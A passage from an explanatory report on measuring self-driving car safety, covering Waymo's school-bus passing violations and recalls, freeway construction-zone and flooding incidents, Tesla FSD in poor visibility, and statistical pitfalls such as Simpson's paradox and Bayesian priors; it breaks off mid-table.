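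A constant error of this size would do little harm, since Waymo's reduction would be 64% instead of 68%. An error that changes over time would do more. If a company began to describe minor bumps in more detail and the model's false acceptances rose from 5% to 10%, the count would rise from 73 to 89, and the crash rate would seem to rise by 22% with no change in the driving. Switching to a newer version of the language model could have the same effect, so analysts would also need to run the new version on the old reports.

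People can correct most of these errors without reading every report. In the example, they could read all 73 reports that the model accepted and a random 100 of the 299 that it rejected. They would remove the 15 wrongly accepted reports and expect to find about two wrongly rejected ones in the sample, which suggests about six among all 299. This takes 173 readings instead of 372, and the difference grows with the number of minor crashes. Researchers should draw a new sample each time, from every company, because a model checked only on Waymo's reports may misclassify reports that another company writes in a different style.

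### Reporting rules outside the United States

EU law links crash reporting to vehicle approval. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, in force since 2022, requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to notify the authorities of serious safety events and to report regularly on how their vehicles perform in service. These reports go to the authorities, whereas NHTSA posts individual crash reports for anyone to download.

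Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to monitor how authorised self-driving vehicles perform, and empowers it to obtain information from the companies responsible for them. The act became law in May 2024, but most of the system depends on further regulations. In 2025 the government was aiming to have the system fully in place in the second half of 2027.

A United Nations working party has drafted a global regulation for automated driving systems that includes monitoring and reporting once vehicles are in service. NHTSA asked for public comment on the draft in 2026 to help the US government decide its position. The regulation would not require American companies to report anything unless NHTSA wrote the requirements into US rules.

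## One hazard through several fixes: Waymo cars and stopped school buses

Crash data do not include cases where a driverless car illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) explains that every US state requires traffic in both directions on an undivided two-lane road to stop while a school bus loads or unloads children. The bus signals with flashing red lights and a stop arm, a stop sign that folds out from its left side. From September 2025, videos showed Waymo's cars driving past these signals, often after first stopping for them. Waymo updated its software to prevent these violations, but more followed.

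### From a video in Atlanta to a recall

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. WXIA-TV, a local television station, aired a video of the incident that month (Michigan Public, 2025). NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists only this incident, but the agency judged the likelihood of earlier ones to be high because the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week.

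Waymo disputed how serious the incident was. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, the company said that its car was leaving a driveway blocked by the bus, that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children.

By late October, the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) in Texas had found 12 violations on its buses' cameras. On 5 November, Waymo assured the district that it had made "certain software updates". Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter sent in reply on 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo's assurance. In one of the five, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The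 district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm, but Waymo declined.

In an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it planned to file a recall, the formal US procedure for correcting a safety defect. Waymo filed one on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. It had already installed the corrected software on all of them by 17 November, so the recall put the defect and the remedy on the federal record without changing any car.

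### A new prediction method and an old feature

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the defect to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo's cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After the change, the software could misidentify a car that had stopped for a bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would then drive past the stop arm to clear the way.

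Waymo says the feature had not caused this behaviour before the prediction method changed. To find the problem, engineers would have needed to run a test at a stopped bus for long enough to see whether the car stayed there.

Waymo's remedy prioritizes staying stopped for a bus with active signals over clearing the way. The company approved it on 30 October as a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule, and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. By then the faulty release had been in wide use for about nine weeks, or roughly 18 million miles at the fleet's weekly mileage that autumn. Waymo reported no collisions related to the defect.

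Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the defect, dated between 25 September and 14 November. But Austin's school district alone had recorded 19 violations by 14 November, so at least seven are not on Waymo's list. Some of those may never have reached Waymo as citations, but others probably had a different cause. The district's count starts in August, before most cars had the new release, and Blad reports that Atlanta's schools count violations from May. Fixing this defect completely might therefore still have left some cars passing stopped buses.

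### The remote assistant's answer on 12 January

Austin's cameras recorded another violation on 1 December, when a bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall* reports three more, on 11, 12 and 19 December. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars. Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026) reports two or three more violations after the test.

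The best-documented violation happened at about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, in daylight on a dry road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot impose rules, opened an investigation on 23 January. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), its preliminary report, gives this sequence:

1. A westbound bus stopped in the right lane of a four-lane street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out.
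2. An empty Waymo car travelling east was the first vehicle to stop for it.
3. Three other cars passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
4. The Waymo car contacted a remote assistant, a person who advises driverless cars from a distance, with the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another car passed the bus in the eastbound lane to the right of the Waymo car.
6. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
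7. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) has an overstated headline, because the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The car had already stopped correctly when a human assistant gave its software a wrong answer. That error mattered only because Waymo's procedure allowed the car to pass the bus based on one person's answer.

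The preliminary report doesn't explain the answer. A flashing light can look dark in a single video frame, and a stream of cars passing the bus could suggest its signals are off. Waymo and the district later tested the buses' lighting patterns, so visibility may have been part of the problem.

The November remedy would probably not have prevented this violation. It keeps the car stopped for a bus with active signals, but the assistant had just told the software that the signals were not active.

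Making the car more cautious can increase this kind of error. Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet meets 4,000 stopped school buses a week, its cars ask for help at 2% of them, and assistants wrongly answer "No" to 1% of the questions. That leads to 0.8 illegal passes a week. If an update makes the cars ask at 5% of buses, these passes rise to 2 a week, even if the software makes fewer mistakes by itself. An operator therefore needs to measure the assistants' error rate as well as the software's.

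Because a wrong "No" can send the car towards children, while a wrong "Yes" makes it wait a little longer, the procedure could require stronger evidence for "No", such as agreement from a second assistant. If each assistant were wrong 1% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000 questions. But they would be looking at the same video, so if it were misleading, both could easily be wrong.

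On 3 December, before the January incident, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to explain the role of remote assistance and the criteria for letting a car proceed past a stopped bus.

### Cameras on the buses

Austin's bus drivers had not reported any of the violations. The Atlanta video prompted the district to check its own recordings, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. All 519 district buses have cameras that record vehicles passing while the stop arm is out, so the district could look back to the first week of school.

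Waymo relied on its own field monitoring as well as the district. The monitoring found an event on 22 September in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. Waymo calls this the first known case of the defect, but does not name the city. In October its engineers noticed that cars were passing stopped buses more often, and found the cause while investigating. The monitoring worked, but slowly. Waymo took eight weeks from the first known event to finish installing the remedy, and outsiders published their video well before the remedy was ready.

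The company's logs are also less reliable for errors like the one on 12 January. If the software accepts an assistant's wrong answer that the signals are off, an automatic search for cars passing buses with active signals may miss the event. The video would still show the stop arm, but someone would have to review it. Recordings from the bus don't depend on the software or the assistant.

Combining the two records would also give an estimate of how many violations are in neither. Suppose the bus cameras record 20 violations, Waymo's monitoring finds 15, and 12 appear in both records. Waymo has then found 12 of the cameras' 20, or 60%. If its 15 are also 60% of all violations, the total is 25. The two records contain 23 different violations, so about two are in neither. The estimate is too low if the same conditions, such as heavy rain, make violations harder for both the cameras and Waymo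 to detect. NHTSA asked Waymo how it had learned of each incident, and the answers would provide part of the data for this calculation.

Bus cameras can help only where districts have them and check the recordings. Los Angeles Unified told Blad that it had no documented violations by driverless cars. That could reflect better driving, different streets or less thorough checking.

### A before-and-after test

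The simplest test of the fix compares the rate of violations before and after it:

rate ratio = (violations after ÷ exposure after) ÷ (violations before ÷ exposure before)

The best measure of exposure would be the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars met in Austin. NHTSA requested this number for every vehicle, but the only public figure is Waymo's statement that its whole fleet meets "thousands" a week. School days are a usable substitute. The table approximates them by counting weekdays except Labor Day, Thanksgiving week and two weeks at Christmas. The last row includes the four December violations, the one on 12 January and another that the NTSB lists for 14 January.

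| Period | Violations in Austin | School days (approximate) | Violations per five school days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix: 19 August to 5 November 2025 | 14 | 56 | 1.3 |
| During installation: 6 to 17 November | 5 | 8 | 3.1 |
| After the fix: 18 November to 14 January 2026 | 6 | 27 | 1.1 |

The rate ratio is (6 ÷ 27) ÷ (14 ÷ 56), or 0.89, a fall of 11%. The 95% interval runs from a 72% fall to a rate about two and a half times as high. The hazard continued after the fix, but there were too few violations to tell whether the fix made it less common.

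Using calendar weeks would make the fix look much more effective. The rate would fall 42%, from 1.24 violations a week to 0.72, mostly because the later period includes three weeks of holidays.

The five violations during installation are hard to classify because some cars already had the new software and the district could not tell which ones. Counting these violations and the eight school days in the "before" period makes the fall 25% instead of 11%. NHTSA asked for the software version in each incident, which would show how to classify these violations.

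The fix might also have eliminated the defect it targeted while other causes of violations remained. If at least seven of the 19 earlier violations had other causes, we would still expect about three violations in the 27 school days after the fix, and there were six. With three expected, six or more would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so the data don't rule this explanation out.

Fleet growth could hide an improvement. If Waymo's cars met 30% more stopped buses per school day after the fix, the rate per encounter would have fallen by 32% instead of 11%. Dividing by miles would not solve this, because a company can add many miles at night or on weekends without meeting any school buses.

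Closer watching has the opposite effect. Suppose cars commit 20 violations in each period, but reviewers find 60% of them before the fix and 90% afterwards, because more people are looking for Waymo cars. The count rises from 12 to 18 even though the driving hasn't changed. Austin's automatic cameras reduce this problem because they were recording throughout. Counts based on complaints or passers-by's videos are much more vulnerable.

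### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its original inquiry and opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, nearly three-quarters of the vehicles the company owns, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026). *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The agency will look for the causes of the later incidents and could press for another recall.

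This statement is strong evidence that the fix did not end the hazard, but it is only weak evidence of how the incident rate changed. Suppose a fleet had 18 incidents in the nine school weeks before a fix and 21 in the 30 school weeks after it. Most incidents came after the fix, but the weekly rate fell 65%, from 2 to 0.7. If the cars also met 50% more buses per week in the later period, the rate per encounter fell 77%. NHTSA's numbers would show whether Waymo's rate also fell, but the agency's filing marks the total as confidential, as the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out.

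The public counts from Austin also don't show most violations happening after the fix, since 19 came before the installation was finished and only six in the next two months. If NHTSA counted all 19, it must know of at least 20 later incidents for the majority to have come after the fix. Those beyond the six presumably come from later months, other cities or Waymo's own records. That would mean the public has seen only some of the incidents, including in the months when Austin's cameras were attracting the most attention.

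Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. If true, this is better evidence of progress than anything available in January. Roughly 20 school weeks passed between the end of March and the opening of the query. At the rate before the fix, Austin alone would have issued about 25 citations in that time. With no citations in 20 weeks, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.15 citations a week, 88% below the rate before the fix.

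However, the claim covers only citations, and a car can pass a stopped bus without being cited. It is also little evidence that the November remedy worked. The Verge Today reported that Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing in early 2026 that the company was still developing fixes and had already added some to its software. Any improvement since March could come from those later changes, better remote assistance or both. The NTSB was also still investigating in mid-November 2026.

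### Few crashes, repeated violations

Waymo defends itself largely by comparing its cars with human drivers. When it announced the recall, Waymo said its November update had already made its cars better than people at stopping for school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The company's Safety Board had also looked at how often people pass buses illegally before it decided on the recall.

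Blad cites a survey-based estimate that drivers in the United States illegally pass stopped school buses 42 million times a year, and NewsNation reports that Austin ISD had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August 2025. Waymo's 19 violations were about 0.3% of that number. Whether that is better than human drivers depends on how often Waymo's cars met a stopped bus. If they accounted for 1% of all such encounters in Austin, their violation rate was about 72% below the human rate, but if they accounted for 0.1%, it was nearly three times the human rate. Waymo has not published the figures needed to calculate that share, so its claim may be right, but outsiders can't check it.

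The district's objection doesn't depend on whether Waymo's cars drive better than people. It had videos of the cars breaking a rule that protects children, it had told the company, and the violations continued. Thousands of cars also share Waymo's software and can repeat the same mistake until engineers correct it, whereas a human driver's mistake is individual. NHTSA's approach is closer to the district's, since the agency is asking whether the remedy corrected a defect, not how the cars compare with human drivers.

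Waymo's low crash rate is a poor measure of this hazard because illegal passes rarely cause deaths. The Verge Today reports that NHTSA attributed 61 deaths to them between 2000 and 2023, or about 2.5 a year. At 42 million passes a year, that is roughly one death per 17 million passes. A company's cars could illegally pass hundreds of buses with no expected deaths, even if their passes were many times more dangerous than those of human drivers. If a Waymo car had injured a child while passing a bus, the company's count of injury crashes through June 2026 would have risen from 183 to 184, and its published reduction would still have been 82%.

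Waymo argues that its cars can still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That probably makes an illegal pass by a Waymo car safer than one by a distracted driver, but a child can step out from behind an obstacle too late for any car to stop. On 23 January 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, in an incident that apparently involved no school bus. The Waymo car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph but still hit the child, who had minor injuries. Waymo says an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The car may well have reacted better than a person could, but waiting for a stopped school bus avoids the need for such a reaction.

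The dispute over pausing the service is harder to settle. If a pause at bus times moved 80,000 miles a week from Waymo's cars to human drivers, the company's own crash rates for Austin imply about one extra injury crash every five weeks. That increase has to be weighed against one or two illegal passes a week, though it would be smaller if people skipped some of those trips. Waymo could also have tried something narrower, such as routing cars away from bus stops at those times. According to NHTSA, it did restrict its freeway driving while it worked on a separate defect involving closed construction zones.

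## Changing roads and weather: closed freeways and poor visibility

The freeway restriction during the school-bus investigation concerned cars that drove into closed construction zones. Roadworks, floods, fog and low sun can expose weaknesses that do not appear in ordinary driving. They also change a fleet's incident rate even when the software stays the same, which makes it harder to tell whether a new release is better than the last one.

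### Cars in closed freeway lanes

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learn of and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where crews were working. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and, on 8 June, decided to recall 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation driving system, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

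Waymo left the form's "cause" field blank, but wrote in its description of the defect that the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding some other freeway hazard. Engineers need a different test for each explanation. They can check recognition by running recordings of cones and signs through the perception software and counting how many it misses. But a car that detects every cone and still drives between them would pass that test. The school-bus defect was similar to the second explanation, because the software put another goal ahead of staying stopped.

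The remedy addresses both explanations. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that enters a zone. It began installing the software on 16 June, resumed some freeway driving on 25 June and finished the installation by 29 June. Better information about planned closures could have kept the cars out of the Phoenix zones even without better perception, but it helps less when a crew starts early or the police close a road after a crash.

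At least 13 cars entered closed zones in April and May, but on only three dates. Cars with the same software that reach the same closure are likely to make the same mistake, so these are not 13 independent events. If they were, the 95% interval for the underlying rate would run from 47% below the observed rate to 71% above it. Treating each date as one event widens the interval, which then runs from 79% below the observed rate to almost three times that rate.

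On 5 November, 19 weeks after freeway driving resumed, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway service in all five areas where it had offered it: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

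Waymo points out that nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and the cars hit nothing, so the incident does not affect the company's crash rates. The November incident shows that the remedy did not end the hazard. Waymo has not published how many active closures its cars approached before and after the update, so we cannot tell whether the remedy made the hazard rarer.

Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. If "reliably" meant entering fewer than one in 1,000 closures, the cars would have to encounter about 3,000 closures without entering any to show this with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. Sending 50 cars past the same row of cones would not count as 50 independent tests. Waymo is still driving on freeways with specialists at the wheel, so it can collect some of this evidence without operating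 driverless cars there.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio (*Transport Topics* gives the city) came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and drove in. Waymo's recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers 3,791 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Better sensors alone would not have corrected the fault, because the car detected the water well enough but responded to it wrongly.

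As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed its cars' operating conditions on the day of the incident, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report once it had a final remedy.

Flooding caused trouble again on 18 November, when several cars could not get through flooded streets in San Francisco and held up traffic, according to Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in an incident registry, describes one car blocking an intersection and another disabled by the water. A car that stops at the edge of a flood is safer than one that drives in,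 but it can still block an ambulance. An operator that counts only cars entering deep water would record an improvement and miss the cars blocking roads.

### Tesla's cameras in fog, glare and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. When glare, fog or dust obscures the cameras' view, the software is supposed to detect this and warn the driver.

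NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes in such conditions. On 18 March 2026, it moved to an engineering analysis, a more detailed investigation that can lead to a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, including one that killed a person in November 2023. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to NHTSA (2026). The agency has not yet found a defect.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect that its view was impaired or warned the driver only immediately before impact. It also describes further crashes in similar surroundings, found in Tesla's files. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

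In fog, a warning can come too late to help. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second (67 mph), the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and the car then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car travels 45 metres before braking starts and 90 metres while braking, or 135 metres in all. If fog limits the view to 60 metres and a stopped lorry comes into sight, the car will reach the lorry in about 2 seconds, and a warning at that point cannot prevent the crash. The system has to warn the driver when the fog begins, or slow the car to about 18 metres per second (40 mph), at which it can stop within 60 metres.

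Tesla started work on an update to its visibility detector in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it, so the agency could not compare crashes before and after the update.

The count of nine is also probably incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. If Tesla improves its labelling, the number of known crashes could rise even if the cars get safer.

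NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, asked Tesla to fill many of these gaps by 12 August. For each crash, the agency asked for the software version, the updates installed and the time between the last visibility warning and the impact. It also asked for monthly mileage by vehicle model and driving mode, but not by weather or light. Analysts could use these figures to calculate a crash rate for FSD as a whole, but to calculate a rate in fog they would have to estimate how much of the driving took place in fog.

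Tesla had posted on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had posted that it can operate in all conditions. In the letter, NHTSA also asked whether such statements match the system's performance, and why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. A driver who believes the car can handle fog and sees a silent yellow message may be slow to take over, even if the detector works perfectly.

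### How software recognises unfamiliar conditions

A visibility detector can be an ordinary classifier, a model trained on images that people have labelled as clear, foggy, dusty or full of glare. It scores each new image between 0 and 1, and the system issues a warning if the score passes a threshold. This works for the conditions in the training data, but a classifier trained without images of wildfire smoke may give smoke a low score.

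Other detectors learn only what normal driving looks like. One common type, an autoencoder, compresses each image into a short list of numbers and tries to rebuild the image from it. Because engineers train it on ordinary roads, it rebuilds ordinary scenes well and unusual ones badly, so a large error is a sign of something unfamiliar. SelfOracle, one of the monitors that Cheng and colleagues compared with EvoEye, works this way. In a third approach, engineers train several copies of a perception model and treat differences between their outputs as a warning.

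All of these methods can fail because they detect unfamiliar scenes rather than dangerous ones. A carnival float may produce a large rebuilding error on a road where the car is having no difficulty. Black ice can look like a wet road, which the detector has processed thousands of times. Thick fog is a particular problem for autoencoders, because a nearly blank grey image is easy to rebuild and can produce a small error. Copies of a model trained on the same data can also make the same mistake, as the two Delft driving systems did.

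To test a detector fairly, engineers leave one condition out of the training data, then measure how often the detector flags that condition and how often it raises false alarms on ordinary roads. They also need to put all the frames from a drive in either the training data or the test data. If frames from one dust storm appear in both, the detector may recognise that storm and still fail in the next. NHTSA asked Tesla for the number of fog, glare and dust examples in each dataset, and for counts of correct warnings, false alarms and misses.

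Those counts depend on the threshold. Take 6,000 minutes of driving, of which 60 have dangerously poor visibility:

| Threshold | Poor-visibility minutes detected | Poor-visibility minutes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 57 | 3 | 297 |
| High | 42 | 18 | 30 |

With the low threshold, more than four in five warnings are false, and drivers may learn to ignore them. The high threshold is far less annoying but misses six times as many dangerous minutes. A company that responds to complaints about needless warnings or braking may therefore make its cars worse in fog. NHTSA asked Tesla how each update since April 2023 that reduced false alarms of this kind had affected misses.

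A detector can score well overall and still do badly in one condition. If 50 of the 60 dangerous minutes are fog and 10 are glare, a detector that catches all of the fog and none of the glare still scores 83%. Response time also matters. A detector that recognises every fog bank after four seconds has a perfect detection rate, but at 30 metres per second the car has driven 120 metres into the fog by then.

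### When the average moves the wrong way

A similar problem affects the incident rate of a whole fleet. Suppose release A drives mostly in summer and release B mostly in a wet winter:

| | Share of miles in clear weather | Incidents per million clear miles | Share of miles in rain | Incidents per million rainy miles | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release A | 90% | 1.0 | 10% | 5.0 | 1.40 |
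| Release B | 60% | 0.8 | 40% | 4.0 | 2.08 |

Weighting each rate by its share of miles gives an overall rate of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 for A and 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.08 for B. Release B has 20% fewer incidents per mile in both kinds of weather, but its overall rate is 49% higher because it drove four times as large a share of its miles in the rain. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

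The overall rate can also fall when safety gets worse. If a release C had 1.1 incidents per million miles in clear weather and 6 in rain, it would be worse than A in both. But if only 3% of its miles were driven in rain, its overall rate would be about 1.25, or 11% lower than A's.

The simplest remedy is to publish the rate for each condition. Analysts who need a single number can then apply both releases' rates to the same mix of weather, much as Waymo does with location in its human benchmark. If 75% of miles were in clear weather and 25% in rain, A would have 2.0 incidents per million miles and B would have 1.6, which restores B's 20% advantage.

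In this example, any fixed mix gives the same 20%, because B is better by the same proportion in both conditions. Real releases rarely improve so evenly. Suppose B had 0.5 incidents per million miles in clear weather but 6 in rain. Weighting both releases by A's mix of weather would make B look 25% better than A, while weighting both by B's mix would make it look 4% worse. Both figures are correct for the mix they use, so an operator that chooses the mix after seeing the results can pick the more favorable one. Publishing the separate rates would show that B is worse in rain.

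Splitting the data by weather removes a bias, but it leaves few incidents in each group. If each release drove 10 million miles, A would have about 5 incidents in the rain and B about 16. Even after combining the clear and rainy comparisons, the 95% interval for B's effect would run from a 62% fall to a 68% rise. Each release would have to drive about 230 million miles to give an 80% chance of detecting the 20% improvement, which is more than a year of driving for Waymo's whole fleet.

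Matched comparisons avoid some of the adjustment for roads and weather. An operator can install the new release on a random half of its cars in a city and leave the old one on the other half for the same weeks. Both halves then encounter the same storms and roadworks, as well as the same conditions that nobody thought to record, such as a broken traffic light. The operator has to dispatch both halves in the same way, because sending the new release only to easier streets would make the comparison unfair. If one closure traps five cars, the analyst should still count it as one event.

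### Crashes by weather and light

*A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. The study paired crashes that were alike in some respects and looked for differences in others. Crashes involving automated driving systems were less likely than human ones in most of the situations studied. The exceptions were dawn and dusk, when the reported likelihood was 5.25 times as high, and turning, when it was 1.98 times as high.

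The study compares the circumstances of crashes and does not divide them by miles driven in each kind of light, so its numbers are not crash rates. Suppose automated cars did 10% of their driving at dawn and dusk, human drivers did 2%, and both had the same crash rate at all hours. Out of 100 crashes in each group, 10 of the automated cars' crashes and 2 of the human drivers' would happen at dawn or dusk. The odds ratio, the usual measure in such a study, would be (10 ÷ 90) ÷ (2 ÷ 98), or about 5.4, even though the risk was the same. The finding may be partly real, because low sun causes trouble for cameras, but the study can't establish how much.

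More recent data give little sign of a general weakness in the dark, since Waymo's advantage over human drivers remained after Scanlon and colleagues adjusted for time of day. But their study does not isolate dawn and dusk or separate wet roads from dry ones. Federal crash reports include the weather and light, so outsiders can count crashes in the rain, but they have no public figure for how many miles a fleet drove in the rain. Operators could produce one by matching their driving logs to hourly weather records.

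### Pausing service in bad conditions

Restricting service is the quickest safety measure. Waymo changed the limits for flooded roads on the day of the San Antonio incident, whereas the construction-zone software took about six weeks from the May incidents to reach every car. A restriction also works before engineers know the cause, but someone has to predict the danger. On 18 November, according to The Machine Record, Waymo was tracking the storm and had already reduced its fleet, but cars got stuck before it paused service at about 11 am. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) also reports the pause. Five days later, the company stopped Bay Area rides ahead of forecast storms (ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026)).

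Whether pausing robotaxi service in a storm makes the public safer depends on what passengers do instead, as with the pause that Austin's school district demanded. Suppose a pause cancels 100,000 miles of rides, and passengers travel three-quarters of those miles in ordinary cars, whose drivers have 8 incidents per million miles. If the robotaxis would have had 4 incidents per million miles, the pause raises expected incidents from 0.4 to 0.6. If flooding would have pushed their rate to 20, the pause cuts expected incidents from 2 to 0.6. An operator should therefore pause service in the conditions its cars handle badly, which may not be the ones that look worst to people.

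Pauses in service also lower the measured incident rate, even if the software hasn't improved. In the earlier example, release A had 5 incidents per million rainy miles. Suppose that four-fifths of those miles were in light rain, at 2 per million, and the rest in heavy rain, at 17. If the operator stops driving in heavy rain, the overall rate falls from 1.4 to about 1.1. The rate in rain falls from 5 to 2 because the remaining rainy miles are all in light rain. Even an analyst who separates wet miles from dry ones would therefore find a 60% improvement, although the car drives no better in any kind of rain.

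The restriction also cuts off the evidence the operator needs to lift it. At Waymo's recent pace, a fleet with 2% of its miles in heavy rain would drive 78,000 such miles a week. If it had no incidents in those miles, it could rule out a rate of 17 incidents per million miles in a little over two weeks. Once the cars stay in the depot during heavy rain, engineers have to rely on simulation and test drives with a specialist at the wheel.

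Analysts can correct for much of the effect of service restrictions on incident rates if operators publish when and where they restricted service. They can then compare releases only in conditions where both were allowed to drive, and report the hours of suspended service alongside the incident rate. A new release that lets the fleet drive in heavy rain may raise the fleet's overall incident rate even if it replaces more dangerous human driving, so judging operators on that rate alone would reward them for keeping their cars parked in such weather.

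## Carrying evidence over to new software and hardware: Bayesian assessment

Bayesian statistics can combine a new release's short driving record with the previous version's much longer one. Analysts must first judge how relevant the old record is, and that judgement may affect the result more than the new miles do.

### Prior and posterior

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes about the incident rate before seeing the new data. Updating the prior with the data gives the posterior. For counts of rare events, analysts usually choose a gamma distribution as the prior. It has two parameters, a and b, and the probability density of a rate r is proportional to

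r^(a − 1) × e^(−br)

The Poisson probability of n incidents in m miles is proportional to r^n × e^(−rm). Multiplying the two expressions gives another gamma distribution, in which a has become a + n and b has become b + m. Its average is the new estimate:

estimated rate = (a + n) ÷ (b + m)

The prior therefore has the same effect as an earlier record of a incidents in b miles. Analysts with little prior knowledge often choose a = 0.5 and b = 0, known as the Jeffreys prior.

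The choice of prior affects how many test miles a company needs. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) criticizes the Jeffreys prior for putting more weight near zero than a flat prior does. After m miles without an incident, a flat prior (a = 1) gives a 95% upper limit on the incident rate of 3 ÷ m, the same as the rule of three, but the Jeffreys prior gives 1.92 ÷ m. A company could therefore cut its required test miles by 36% by switching from the flat prior to the Jeffreys prior, without any new evidence about the car. The paper concludes that Bayesian statistics alone does not justify less driving.

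### How much an old mile counts

Suppose the old version had 4 incidents in 20 million miles and the new one has had 1 in 2 million. The analyst can multiply the old incidents and miles by a discount factor d between 0 and 1, a method that statisticians call a power prior. With the Jeffreys prior, the estimate per million miles is

estimated rate = (0.5 + 4d + 1) ÷ (20d + 2)

| Discount factor | Old record counts as | Estimated rate per million miles | 95% interval | Probability that the rate is below 0.5 |
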